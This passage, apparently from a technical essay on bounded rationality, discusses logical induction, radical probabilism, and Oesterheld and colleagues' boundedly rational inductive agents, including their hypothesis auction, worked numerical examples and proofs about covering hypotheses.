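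The criterion does not guarantee correct odds on any particular day. The market would still be a logical inductor if we replaced its prices on the first million days with nonsense. A trader who bought one pseudorandom digit a day at 30 cents throughout that period would gain about $200,000, which is large but finite. The criterion therefore allows an agent to price the first digit of pi at 0.7, as long as it does not keep returning to 0.7 forever.

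The criterion also does not select a single set of prices, so different logical inductors can disagree on any given day. The forum discussion *the set of logical inductors is not convex* explains that a mixture of two logical inductors, which averages their prices, need not be a logical inductor itself, because a trader can exploit sentences that refer to the mixture's own prices.

There is also no useful bound on how long learning takes. The theorems guarantee that for every margin of error there is a day after which the price stays within it, but they don't limit how late that day can be. One possible reason for delay is the way the construction weights traders. The fiftieth trader on the list starts with a weight of less than a quadrillionth, so even a trader with an excellent method may need a very long time to influence the price.

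The algorithm is not practical either. It has to consider a growing collection of traders and search for prices that nearly balance all their orders at once. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't use its resources efficiently or decide which questions are worth thinking about, so Savage's bettor would still not know whether computing the digit was worth the effort. The algorithm also produces prices rather than choices, and using those prices to calculate expected utilities can go wrong when an option's value depends on what someone predicts the agent will do.

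Some of the missing properties cannot be combined with the others. For example, one might want a reasoner to become certain of a general claim after checking every instance. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but the axioms cannot prove it, a logical inductor's credence in it settles strictly between 0 and 1, even as the deductive process confirms it for one even number after another. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computable method can approximate credences that reach certainty in all such cases, avoid dogmatism and are coherent even in a weak sense.

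### Changing one's mind without new evidence

A logical inductor's credences often change without conditioning. On the standard Bayesian picture, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes it, an agent becomes absolutely certain of its evidence and may then condition on it. But a price in the inductor's market can move from 0.7 to 0.6 because a trader with a good record has placed a larger order, without any sentence becoming certain.

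Demski, who is also one of Oesterheld's co-authors, said in a talk that a much older philosophy contains more or less the same insight. This is radical probabilism, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed without being concerned with logical uncertainty. Demski's post *Radical Probabilism* identifies three assumptions behind the view that every rational change of belief is a case of conditioning:

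- Only observations give an agent reason to change its credences.
- The agent becomes certain of whatever it observes.
- Credences conditional on the observation stay the same when the agent makes it.

Radical probabilism rejects all three as general requirements. Suppose you see a cloth in dim light and become 80 percent confident that it is red. Jeffrey doubted that there was any proposition you had become certain of that could explain the 80 percent. He proposed a rule for such cases that keeps only the third assumption. If the agent's credence in B changes to q, its new credence in any other claim A should be

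q × c(A given B) + (1 − q) × c(A given not-B).

Jeffrey's rule is also useful for logic. Suppose an agent has credence 0.2 that a large number is prime. Its credence that a certain code is safe is 0.9 if the number is prime and 0.1 if it is not, or 0.26 overall. A quick test then raises its credence that the number is prime to 0.95. By the rule, its credence that the code is safe should rise to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. If the test had raised its credence that the number is prime to 1, the rule would be the same as ordinary conditioning.

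Jeffrey allowed even freer changes, in which the conditional credences change too. For example, you may have no idea what you would think about the safety of codes if you saw a convincing proof of a surprising theorem, because you would have to think it through first.

### The Dutch book for conditioning

According to a well-known argument, anyone who updates other than by conditioning is open to a Dutch book. The bread distributor, for example, has credence 0.6 that the sky will be dark and credence 2/3 in rain if it is. Suppose a bookmaker knows that the distributor will change his credence in rain to only 0.5 if he sees a dark sky.

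1. Beforehand, the bookmaker sells him a $1 bet on rain for 66 cents, with a refund if the sky is not dark.
2. The bookmaker also sells him, for 5 cents, a bet that pays 10 cents if the sky is dark.
3. If the sky is dark, the bookmaker buys back the bet on rain for 51 cents, which the distributor accepts because he now values it at 50.

The distributor loses money whether or not the sky is dark. If it is, the bookmaker gains 15 cents on the first bet and loses 5 on the second. If it is not, he refunds the 66 cents and keeps the 5.

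*Radical Probabilism* points out that the bookmaker has to know in advance how the distributor will update. If the distributor's credence rose to 0.8 instead, the bookmaker would lose money by buying back the bet. The argument therefore shows that an agent with a known plan for updating should plan to condition, at least if it becomes certain of its evidence. It does not cover an agent that changes its mind in ways neither it nor the bookmaker can predict. A bounded agent is often in this position because it can know exactly which computation it is about to run without knowing the result.

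On this view, an agent is rational if a certain class of opponents cannot exploit it, so the standard depends on which opponents are included. If they included a bookmaker who knows every digit of pi, the agent would again have to be logically omniscient. Logical induction includes only efficiently computable traders, but it lets them take some risk, whereas a traditional Dutch book must be certain to succeed. Allowing risk makes it possible to rule out poor calibration. If events to which an agent gives credence 0.8 happen 90 percent of the time, nobody can be sure of winning the next bet, but a trader who keeps buying bets on them at the agent's price will profit in the long run.

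Demski concludes that no single change of credence is irrational in itself, except raising a credence from exactly 0. A series of changes can still be irrational. For example, if a credence swings between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a trader can make unlimited profit by buying low and selling high.

A rational agent should also expect its credence to stay the same on average. If it has credence 0.5 that a digit is 1 and is about to compute the digit, it expects its credence to become 1 or 0 with equal probability, which averages to 0.5. If it instead expected its credence to average 0.7 tomorrow, a bookmaker could buy a bet from it at today's lower price and expect to sell it back at a profit. This requirement assumes that the agent trusts the process that will change its credences. Demski's radical probabilist would trust further thought but not a pill that scrambled its beliefs.

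### A Bayesian reply

A bounded agent may know the formula it uses to update its beliefs and still be unable to predict the updates until it has computed them. For example, anyone can read the market algorithm's program, but they have to run it to learn next year's prices. The Bayesian in the dialogue in Demski's post argues that an account of rational belief should give a formula for changing one's mind, and that because any formula is predictable, it must agree with conditioning or at least with Jeffrey's rule. This would be right for an agent that could instantly work out what its formula implied.

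A Bayesian can also use Hintikka's impossible worlds to treat thinking as a kind of observation, so that the agent conditions on a computation's output. This works well for a single computation. To treat all thinking this way, the agent would need credences about the results of all the computations it might run and about how those results bear on one another. Most bounded agents do not have enough computation to work out what these credences imply. An observer can still describe the agent as a Bayesian whose evidence is partly hidden, but that description alone does not guarantee that the agent's credences will converge or be calibrated.

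The Bayesian in the dialogue says that when credences fail to converge, the starting credences were badly chosen. Suppose an agent is sure that a coin lands heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time and gives each possibility credence 1/2, but the coin is in fact fair. Whenever the agent has seen equally many heads and tails, its credences return to 1/2, and the next toss raises one of them to 2/3. With a fair coin, this happens infinitely often, so the credences never settle. The agent should, it seems, simply have given some credence to a fair coin from the start.

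Demski's Jeffrey answers with a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on. An agent that treats the tosses as independent, with an unknown chance of heads, will again keep changing its mind. The Bayesian can add this pattern to the possibilities, but Jeffrey can then think of another. Demski is not sure who would win in the end, but he suspects that any starting credences that always converged would be either uncomputable or useless for other reasons. A Bayesian who faces only a limited range of problems may still be able to choose starting credences that always converge on those problems.

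A stronger Bayesian reply is that logical induction has starting credences too, namely the weights on the traders. Someone has to choose the order in which the algorithm lists the traders, and a different order gives different prices on the early days. The theorems hold for any order and don't require any trader to have a correct model of the world, whereas a Bayesian usually has to assume that the truth, or something close to it, is among the possibilities considered. But this advantage concerns the long run. On the day of the first bet, the order can determine whether the price of the digit is 0.5 or 0.7, and neither the Bayesian nor the logical inductor has a further reason to prefer one price to the other.

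## What standard can be set for choices that are learned?

The deductive process behind a logical inductor eventually settles every provable or refutable sentence, whether or not anyone has bet on it. But an agent that chooses between options usually learns only the reward from the option it took. If it never tries another option, it may never find out that the other one was better. A standard for learned choice therefore has to specify which options an agent must try and what results would justify no longer trying them.

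Oesterheld and colleagues set a standard by comparing the agent with hypotheses. A hypothesis is a rule that, for each decision, recommends an option and predicts a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, does not overestimate its rewards on average in the limit, and it keeps rejecting a hypothesis only if tests show that the hypothesis's recommendations yield less than predicted.

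### One choice and one reward per round

The agent faces a sequence of decision problems, numbered t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each problem is a finite list of options. The agent chooses one and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The problems need not resemble one another. The first might be a bet on a digit of pi and the second a choice between routes through 50 cities. Later problems may also depend on the agent's earlier choices.

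This setting resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler plays one of several slot machines in each round and sees only what that machine pays. Bandit theory assumes that each of the other machines would have paid a definite amount, and it measures the gambler's performance against those amounts. Oesterheld and colleagues leave the reward of an untaken option undefined, so their standard cannot refer to it. This makes little difference for a bet on a digit of pi, which is the same whether or not anyone bets on it, but it matters when rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice.

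The agent aims to get the highest reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds. Suppose an agent can choose between rewards of 0.5 and 0.6 in every round until it takes the 0.6, after which every round gives only 0.1. An agent that always takes 0.5 earns almost five times as much in the long run as one that takes 0.6 in the first round. It nevertheless fails this criterion, because it keeps turning down the higher reward in the current round. The criterion is therefore a standard for learning to make separate decisions well, and planning ahead would need a different one.

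### Estimates and promises

In each round, the agent states an estimate e_t, a number between 0 and 1, of the reward it will get from its choice. It needs no credences about digits or theorems, and no estimates for the options it leaves. Its cumulative overestimation after T rounds is

L_T = (e₁ − r₁) + (e₂ − r₂) + … + (e_T − r_T).

The agent does not overestimate if, for every positive margin, however small, there is a round after which the average L_T/T never exceeds that margin. The average may be negative, so the agent is allowed to underestimate its rewards.

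Suppose an agent always bets on a remote binary digit of pi instead of taking a sure 0.6, and always estimates that the bet will pay 0.7. If the digits are pseudorandom, it overestimates by about 0.2 a round on average. It could meet the condition by lowering its estimates to 0.5, or even to 0, while still making the same bets, so the condition limits the agent's estimates but not its choices.

Hypotheses push the estimates up. In round t, a hypothesis h recommends an available option and promises a reward p_t between 0 and 1. For example, one hypothesis might always recommend the sure payment and promise exactly that amount. The agent rejects h in round t if h promises more than the agent expects to get, that is, if p_t > e_t.

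The criterion is always relative to a chosen class of hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues mostly use all efficiently computable hypotheses, but the class could also consist of three-layer neural networks or programs that fit into eight megabytes. The class should contain every hypothesis the agent is willing to consider, much as a Bayesian gives some initial credence to every possibility that might be true.

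### When may an agent keep rejecting a hypothesis?

To find out whether a hypothesis keeps its promises, the agent has to follow its advice. A test set for h is a set of rounds in which the agent chose the option that h recommended. The record of h after T rounds is the sum of reward minus promise over the tests so far:

l_T = the sum, over all tests t up to round T, of (r_t − p_t).

A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 from its record. One that promises 0.4 and delivers 0.5 gains 0.1.

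An agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis in only finitely many rounds, or if the hypothesis's record goes to minus infinity in the rounds where the agent rejects it. In the second case, for any number such as −100, the agent may reject the hypothesis only finitely often while the hypothesis's record is above that number. A few disappointing tests therefore don't justify rejecting the hypothesis forever, and the agent has to keep testing it.

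Suppose the sure payment is 0.6 in every round, and a hypothesis always recommends the digit of pi and promises 0.9. An agent that normally takes the sure payment and estimates 0.6 rejects this hypothesis in every round. It could test the hypothesis in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which gives 20 tests in the first million rounds. Each test lowers the record by 0.4 on average, so the record would be around −8 after a million rounds and keep falling without limit. The tests would reduce the agent's earnings of roughly 600,000 by only about 2, because each test replaces a sure 0.6 with an average of 0.5.

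The agent doesn't have to test hypotheses that it rejects only finitely often. Suppose two options have rewards of 1/3 and 2/3, and a hypothesis recommends the first and promises 1/3. The promise is accurate, but the recommended option is worse, and an agent that estimates a reward of 2/3 can ignore the hypothesis.

A hypothesis might also give good advice in even rounds and promise far too much in odd ones. The agent could then run all its tests in odd rounds and reject the hypothesis in every round, including the even ones. The agent cannot dismiss the good advice this way if the class also contains a second hypothesis that gives the same advice in even rounds but promises 0 in odd ones. No reward is below 0, so testing the second hypothesis in an odd round can never lower its record. A hypothesis can therefore specialise in the decisions it handles well by promising 0 for the others.

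### How the two conditions work together

An agent is a BRIA for a class of hypotheses if it does not overestimate and it covers every hypothesis in the class. Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can do this by letting the hypotheses bid against one another in an auction.

The agent that always bets on the digit instead of taking a sure 0.6 cannot satisfy both conditions. If its estimates stay at 0.7, it overestimates by 0.2 a round. If it lowers them to 0.5, it rejects the hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6. In any test of this hypothesis, the payment would equal the promised amount, so its record is always 0 and the agent has no grounds for rejecting it forever. To satisfy both conditions, the agent must earn more, which it can do by taking the sure payment.

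Coverage also explains why the condition on estimates concerns only the long-run average. Suppose the agent takes the sure 0.6 and estimates exactly 0.6 in every round. A hypothesis that recommends the same option and promises 0.6 + 0.1/t² in round t promises slightly too much every time. But the excess over all rounds adds up to less than 0.17, so the hypothesis's record never falls below −0.17. From some round on, the agent therefore has to estimate at least as much as this hypothesis promises, which is slightly more than 0.6. If the condition on estimates forbade every overestimate, no agent could satisfy both it and coverage here. The average condition allows overestimates that shrink towards zero.

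### The repeated bet on pi

In round t of the repeated pi bet, the agent chooses between the 2^t-th binary digit of pi and a sure payment x_t, which may change each round. If the digits are pseudorandom, a good bounded agent should learn to take the digit when x_t is below 1/2 and the sure payment when x_t is above 1/2.

To see how the criterion leads to this result, suppose x_t is 0.6 in odd rounds and 0.2 in even rounds. The table below lists four ways of choosing, with the conditions added from left to right. "Allowed" means that some series of estimates would let the agent meet all the conditions up to that point.

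| Way of choosing | Average reward | No overestimation | Also covers the sure-payment hypothesis | Also covers the digit hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payment at 0.6, digit at 0.2 | 0.55 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Always the digit | 0.50 | allowed | allowed | excluded |
| Always the sure payment | 0.40 | allowed | allowed | excluded |
| Digit at 0.6, sure payment at 0.2 | 0.35 | allowed | excluded | excluded |

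**No overestimation.** This condition alone excludes none of the four. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the estimates need not make sense in any particular round. An agent that always takes the digit can alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, which average 1/2, as its rewards do. An agent that always takes the sure payment can use the previous round's payment as its estimate. When its errors are summed, they cancel almost completely, because nearly every payment is added once and subtracted once.

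A BRIA must cover the sure-payment hypothesis, which recommends the sure payment and promises x_t. The hypothesis has a record of 0 on every test set, so a BRIA can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least x_t. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must be at least the average of x_t, which is 0.4. This excludes the agent that makes the choices the wrong way round, which earns 0.35. The requirement permits the agent that always takes the sure payment, which earns exactly 0.4, even though it accepts 0.2 in every second round when the digit would pay 0.5 on average.

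The digit hypotheses always recommend the digit and promise slightly less than 1/2, such as 0.45, 0.49 or 0.499. The agent that always takes the sure payment never tests them. If it estimates 0.2 in even rounds, it rejects them forever without any evidence against them, so it does not cover them. If it raises its estimates to almost 1/2 in those rounds, it overestimates, because it still earns only 0.2.

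If the agent covers all these hypotheses, its estimate must in the limit be at least the larger of x_t and 1/2. The agent must then earn that much on average. In the example, the required average is (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55. An agent that cannot predict the digits can reach 0.55 only by taking the sure payment in almost all odd rounds and the digit in almost all even ones. An agent that always takes the digit earns only 0.5, so it does not meet the requirement.

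### Why the digit hypotheses promise less than 1/2

An honest hypothesis can start badly. *Expansion of Pi in base 2 (or, binary expansion of Pi)*, an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists the 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th, 32nd and 64th binary digits of pi after the point as 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. If the agent tests the hypothesis that promises 0.45 in each of the first six rounds, the rewards add up to 2 and the promises to 2.7, so the record is −0.7. If the later digits behave like coin tosses, each further test adds 0.05 on average, and it would take about 14 more tests to bring the record back to 0. The agent may reject the hypothesis in the meantime, but as the tests continue, the record grows without limit and the rejections have to stop.

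A hypothesis that promised exactly 1/2 would not have this steady gain. Its record would rise and fall like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, occasionally reaching new lows. An agent could limit its rejections to those rounds and so reject the hypothesis infinitely often while still covering it. The smaller promises avoid this problem, and because they can be as close to 1/2 as we like, they still force the estimate up to 1/2 in the limit.

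The argument also requires that the agent's choice of test rounds be unrelated to the digits. An agent that could compute the digits might test the digit hypotheses only in rounds where the digit is 0. Every test would then pay nothing, and the hypotheses' records would fall without limit even though they are right about the average. If no hypothesis in the class could predict the digits, this agent might satisfy the criterion and still accept 0.2 in almost every even round. Oesterheld and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the digits are unpredictable to the agent as well as to the hypotheses.

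### Why not simply repeat what has worked?

A simpler standard would be to repeat choices that have led to high rewards. The psychologist Edward Thorndike stated this as a law of animal learning, the law of effect, in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). According to this law, a response that satisfies the animal becomes more firmly connected with the situation, so the animal is more likely to repeat it when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. In one of Thorndike's illustrations, a cat can open the door of a box by turning a button. He expected the cat to learn this quickly if the door opened one second after it turned the button, but almost certainly never if the door opened after 500 seconds.

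In Oesterheld and colleagues' setting, each reward arrives before the next choice, so delays are not a problem for the agent. But situations seldom recur exactly. Every round of the pi bet, for example, concerns a new digit. Thorndike thought that an animal in an unfamiliar situation may respond as it would in a similar one, but this raises the question of which similarities count. The same question arises for the version in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018), where an agent does what has been followed by high rewards in past problems of a similar structure.

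One way around this is to apply the law to policies, which are general rules for choosing, instead of to single responses. The agent tries several policies and increasingly follows those that have earned the most reward. However, a good policy can look bad if the agent tested it on problems that offered little reward.

Oesterheld and colleagues show this with an agent that chooses from a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and receives the chosen number as its reward. One policy always takes the largest number. A second takes the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. The first policy is better because it never earns less and often earns more.

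Suppose odd rounds offer 0.2 and 0.4, while even rounds offer 0.6 and 0.9. The agent tests the first policy in odd rounds and the second in even rounds.

| Policy | Reward in tests | Average if followed in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Take the largest number | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Take the smallest number above 1/2, if any | 0.6 | 0.50 |

The agent concludes from the tests that the second policy is better. If it follows that policy from then on, it loses 0.15 a round on average.

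Promises solve this problem because they reflect how good the available options are. Suppose each policy promises the number it is about to choose. The policy of taking the largest number promises and delivers 0.4 in odd rounds, so its low rewards there do not count against it. In even rounds it promises 0.9. An agent that follows the second policy in those rounds cannot honestly estimate more than 0.6, so the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis with a record of 0. To satisfy the criterion, the agent must come to earn 0.65 on average, which requires taking the 0.9 in almost all even rounds.

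For this to work, a good policy needs suitable promises. If the policy of taking the largest number promised only 0.3 in every round, it would always keep its promise, but an agent earning 0.4 and 0.6 would never have to test it. A large class of hypotheses avoids this by pairing the same policy with many different promises. Hypotheses that promise too much get a bad record when the agent tests them, and those that promise too little have no effect.

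### Could fairer tests replace promises?

We could instead require the agent to test both policies on the same kinds of problem, but then it would have to know which features of a problem matter. Alternating between the two policies causes the bias in the example above, because the good and bad problems alternate as well. Switching every two rounds would work in that example but would fail if the good and bad problems also came in pairs. Oesterheld and colleagues state that for every deterministic testing procedure, there is some sequence of problems on which the tests are biased.

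An agent that tossed a coin to decide which policy to test would avoid this bias, as long as the coin was independent of the problems and the rewards. With enough tests, each policy would face the same mixture of good and bad problems. Medical researchers assign patients to treatments at random for the same reason. In the example, the policy of taking the largest number would average about 0.65 in its tests, and the other about 0.50.

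Oesterheld and colleagues accept that most artificial agents could randomise in practice, but they do not want a theory of rational choice to depend on randomisation. Promises let an agent without a source of randomness compare policies it has tested on different problems.

### A standard for the whole sequence

Someone who knew the 10^100-th binary digit of pi could write a hypothesis that recommends the better option in that bet and promises exactly what it pays. An agent that rejects this hypothesis in that round does not violate the criterion, since finitely many rejections need no justification. The agent may likewise reject a hypothesis that stores any finite number of answers and promises 0 once they run out, so programs that merely print the right answer do not undermine the criterion.

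Suppose instead that a fast method picks out infinitely many rounds in which the digit is 1 about 70 percent of the time. A hypothesis could recommend the digit and promise a reward of 0.69 in those rounds, and promise 0 in all others. If the method runs within the time limit that defines the class, a BRIA has to cover this hypothesis. If the agent cannot predict the digits better than the method does, it will eventually estimate at least 0.69 in those rounds. As long as those rounds make up a steady share of all rounds, the agent's average reward must also rise to match its estimates. The agent may ignore a method that is too slow for the class, so the class determines which patterns the agent must learn to use.

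No single choice can violate the criterion. We could replace a BRIA's choices, estimates and rewards in the first million rounds with arbitrary ones, and it would still be a BRIA if all later rounds stayed the same. The same is true of a logical inductor's early prices. The BRIA's cumulative overestimation would change by at most two million, which does not affect the average in the limit. Each hypothesis's record would also change by a limited amount, so any record that went to minus infinity would still do so.

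An agent can meet the criterion even if it makes infinitely many choices that look like mistakes. The agent that tested the promise of 0.9 gave up a sure 0.6 to bet on the digit in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In those rounds, it made the same choice and got the same reward as the agent that always bets on the digit. But it went back to the sure payment after each test, while the other agent kept betting on the digit no matter how often it lost.

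## Can a bounded agent meet that standard, and what does it gain?

A BRIA must keep testing every hypothesis whose predicted reward continues to exceed the agent's own estimate, without noticeably lowering its average reward. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent can do this by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round, which takes only slightly more computation than the hypotheses themselves. In the long run, the agent's average reward is then at least as high as both any guaranteed payoff that a fast method can find and the mean of a payoff that the agent cannot predict.

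### An auction among hypotheses

The agent keeps an account for each hypothesis, and the balance is the hypothesis's wealth. Each round has four steps:

1. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
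4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance, which shrinks as the rounds go by.

One suitable allowance for hypothesis i in round n is 1/(n × i²). Hypothesis 1 receives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in successive rounds, and hypothesis 2 receives a quarter of those amounts.

A hypothesis that bids 0.6 and earns a reward of 0.6 breaks even every time it wins. If the reward is less than its bid, it loses the difference from its wealth, and once it has no wealth it cannot win again, however high a reward it predicts.

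### Seven rounds by hand

As an illustration, suppose the sure payment in the repeated pi bet is 0.6 in every round, and there are only two hypotheses, each with a starting wealth of 1. Hypothesis 1 recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6. Hypothesis 2, the overpromising one, recommends the digit and promises 1.

| Round | Bid for the sure payment | Bid for the digit | Agent's choice | Reward | Overpromising hypothesis's wealth afterwards |
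|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | digit | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.25 | sure payment | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.38 | sure payment | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.46 | sure payment | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.52 | sure payment | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.57 | sure payment | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.61 | digit | 0 | 0.04 |

The bet in round 1 is on the 2nd binary digit of pi after the point, which is 0. The overpromising hypothesis pays 1, gets nothing back and has only its allowance of 1/4 left. It cannot outbid 0.6 again until round 7, when its allowances have added up to 0.61. The agent's estimate in that round is therefore 0.61, although the hypothesis still promises 1. The round 7 bet is on the 128th digit, which is also 0, so the hypothesis is again left with almost no money.

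The hypothesis needs another 0.6 of allowance before each return, and the allowance keeps shrinking, so the round number grows about elevenfold from one return to the next. The next returns come in rounds 73 and 800, then at about rounds 8,800 and 97,000. A digit of 1 in a test doesn't make the next return come sooner. It raises the hypothesis's wealth to just over 1, and the hypothesis keeps winning with bids of 1 until a digit is 0. It then loses everything except the allowance it has received since the test began, which leaves it with the same wealth it would have had by then if the first digit had been 0.

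Over a million rounds, the agent bets on the digit about ten times on average and loses about 2 out of a possible 600,000 by doing so. Each return also lowers the hypothesis's record by 1, because the record stays the same while the digit is 1 and drops when a 0 breaks the promise and ends the run. The record therefore goes to minus infinity, as coverage requires, though very slowly.

### Why the allowance must shrink but never run out

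The allowances for each hypothesis must add up to infinity. Suppose hypothesis 2 received 1/(4n²) in round n instead of 1/(4n). Its allowances would then add up to only about 0.41, so after losing its wealth in round 1 it could never bid 0.6 again. The agent would reject it forever after a single test. This would do no harm here, but an unlucky start could also make the agent permanently reject a hypothesis that gives good advice.

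The total allowance per round must also shrink to zero on average, because hypotheses can spend it on overestimates. If the overpromising hypothesis received 0.1 in every round, it could win again about every seventh round. It would spend its allowance on bids that exceed the reward from the digits, and the agent would overestimate by an average of about 0.1 per round forever.

The allowance 1/(n × i²) meets both requirements. For any fixed i, its sum over all rounds is infinite, because the sum of 1/n is infinite and i² is constant. In round n, the allowances of all the hypotheses add up to (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/n, or about 1.64/n. Over the first million rounds, the total is about 24, an average of about 0.00002 a round.

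Oesterheld and colleagues' construction starts every hypothesis with a wealth of 0, because the class usually contains infinitely many hypotheses. If each began with 1, infinitely many overpromising hypotheses could lose their wealth one after another, and the agent might overestimate in every round.

### Why the auction meets both conditions

The agent's estimates are the bids that the winners pay, so the bookkeeping of the auction limits how far the agent can overestimate. With a starting wealth of 0,

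total estimates − total rewards = total allowance − total wealth.

No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, so wealth is never negative, and the cumulative overestimation is at most the total allowance. The average allowance per round goes to zero, so the agent does not overestimate in the limit.

To show coverage, suppose the agent rejects a hypothesis in infinitely many rounds. If the hypothesis won only finitely many auctions, its allowance would eventually raise its wealth above 1, and from then on it could bid its full promise. The agent's estimate is the highest bid, so the hypothesis's promise could not exceed the estimate, and the agent would no longer reject it. The hypothesis must therefore win infinitely many auctions, and the agent tests it each time it wins.

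These tests also have to justify the rejections. Whenever the agent rejects the hypothesis, the hypothesis has less wealth than it promises, so its wealth is below 1. Its wealth equals its total allowance so far, plus the rewards from its tests, minus its bids. Its bids never exceed its promises, so its record is at most its wealth minus that allowance. Whenever the agent rejects the hypothesis, the record is therefore less than 1 minus the total allowance so far, which goes to minus infinity.

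### How much computation the auction needs

Even a fast computer cannot collect infinitely many bids in one round, so the agent brings hypotheses in gradually. A hypothesis that has not yet received an allowance has no wealth and can only bid 0, so the agent does not need to run it. If a new hypothesis joins each time the round number doubles, only about 20 are active by round 1,000,000.

The agent's computing time in a round is roughly the number of active hypotheses times the running time of the slowest one. If every hypothesis in the class runs in O(g(t)) time, the agent can run in O(g(t) × q(t)), where q(t) is a factor that grows without limit. The designer can make q(t) grow as slowly as desired by admitting hypotheses more slowly, as long as the schedule for admitting them is quick to compute. The logical induction algorithm, by contrast, may have to run far longer than the traders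 it is designed to withstand.

An agent that does little work per round can still learn slowly. With the allowance 1/(n × i²), hypothesis number 10 needs more than 10^25 rounds to collect 0.6. With 1/(√n × i²), it needs about a thousand. But the larger allowance permits more bad bids, which raises the limit on the agent's total overestimation in the first million rounds from about 24 to about 3,300. Both allowances satisfy the conditions, so the choice between them depends on how many rounds the designer expects and how much the agent loses by testing.

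### A hypothesis that the agent never follows

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent needs at least some running time beyond the limit for the hypotheses it has to cover. If the agent kept to the same limit, one of those hypotheses could run the agent's own program to find out what the agent is about to choose, recommend a different option and promise 1. In rounds where the agent has only one option or already estimates 1, the hypothesis would promise 0.

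The agent would reject this contrary hypothesis whenever it promised 1 and, by construction, would never follow it in those rounds. Testing the hypothesis in other rounds cannot lower its record, because no reward is below 0. The agent would therefore keep rejecting the hypothesis without evidence, so the agent would not be a BRIA for that class. The argument requires infinitely many rounds in which the agent has a real choice and estimates less than 1. The repeated pi bet provides them, since an agent that nearly always estimated 1 would overestimate its rewards.

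This argument does not apply to the auction, because the auction takes slightly too long for any hypothesis in the class to simulate. Without time limits, the argument applies to every computable agent, so none can cover all computable hypotheses.

Because of this result, a BRIA can be called "optimal given its own resources" only relative to a class of hypotheses slightly less powerful than itself. A faster machine lets the agent cover a larger class, but the same argument then applies to hypotheses as powerful as that machine. Bounded optimality has no such gap, because some program always has the highest average score among those that fit on a given machine. Oesterheld and colleagues reply that such programs are generally hard to design, whereas BRIAs can be built for any sequence of decisions, though they behave sensibly only in the limit.

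The proof does not show that an agent loses any reward by ignoring the contrary hypothesis. In the pi bet, that hypothesis promises 1 from the digit whenever the agent takes the sure 0.6, and promises 1 from the sure 0.6 whenever the agent takes the digit. The second promise is obviously false, because the sure option always pays 0.6. Yet under the criterion, an agent may reject a hypothesis forever only if the hypothesis has failed tests. This is arguably too strict, but a looser rule would have to specify which promises an agent may dismiss without a test.

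### Securing a guaranteed payoff

The argument about the sure payment in the pi bet generalises. Suppose every round has an option that gives a reward of at least L_t whenever the agent takes it, and a fast method can find this option and compute L_t. Then, in the long run, a BRIA that covers all efficiently computable hypotheses gets an average reward per round at least as high as the average of L_t.

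The proof applies the same argument to a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises L_t, because that hypothesis never breaks its promise.

The guarantee can come from a method for finding good options instead of a number printed on the option. Suppose each round asks for a route through a new list of cities, and the reward is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the chosen one. If a fast method always finds a route at most 50 percent longer than the shortest, it guarantees a reward of at least 2/3. A BRIA will then average at least 2/3, even if nobody learns any of the shortest routes.

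Oesterheld and colleagues interpret the theorem as protection against schemes for extracting money. For example, the two bets on rain and no rain together lose 10 cents whatever happens. If a BRIA's only options are to decline them for a reward of 0.5 or buy both for a reward of 0.4, it must average at least 0.5 in the long run, so the share of rounds in which it buys them shrinks to zero. It may still buy them occasionally, perhaps to test a hypothesis that recommends them, whereas under the traditional Dutch book argument even one such purchase is a failure.

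The theorem does not help if the option with the guaranteed reward is hard to find. For example, each round might offer a reward of 1 for naming the prime factors of a new 1,000-digit number, with the right answer listed among millions of wrong ones. No known method picks out the right answer quickly on an ordinary computer.

### What counts as random for a bounded agent

An option whose payoff depends on the digits of pi guarantees nothing in any single round. To show that a BRIA learns to value such options at 1/2, we need a definition of unpredictable payoffs, similar to the definition of unpredictable sentences in logical induction.

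Let y_t be the payoff of an option in round t and μ_t its supposed mean, which may change from round to round. Consider a rule that selects infinitely many rounds, deciding on each round before its payoff is known. Let k_T be the number of rounds it has selected up to round T. The payoffs are random with means μ_t, relative to a time limit, if for every such rule that keeps to the limit,

(1/k_T) × the sum, over the selected rounds up to T, of (y_t − μ_t) → 0 as T → ∞.

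This is a time-limited version of a notion of randomness named after Richard von Mises, Abraham Wald and Alonzo Church. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … averages 1/2 but is not random in this sense, because a rule that picks the even rounds selects only 1s. A rule may also use any information revealed so far, such as a note attached to one of the options that states a later digit of pi.

Oesterheld and colleagues' printed definition leaves out the division by k_T, but their proof uses it. Without the division, no sequence of binary digits could be random with mean 1/2. Each term y_t − μ_t would be 1/2 or −1/2, so the sum would change by 1/2 at every step and could not converge to 0.

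### Valuing unpredictable payoffs at their mean

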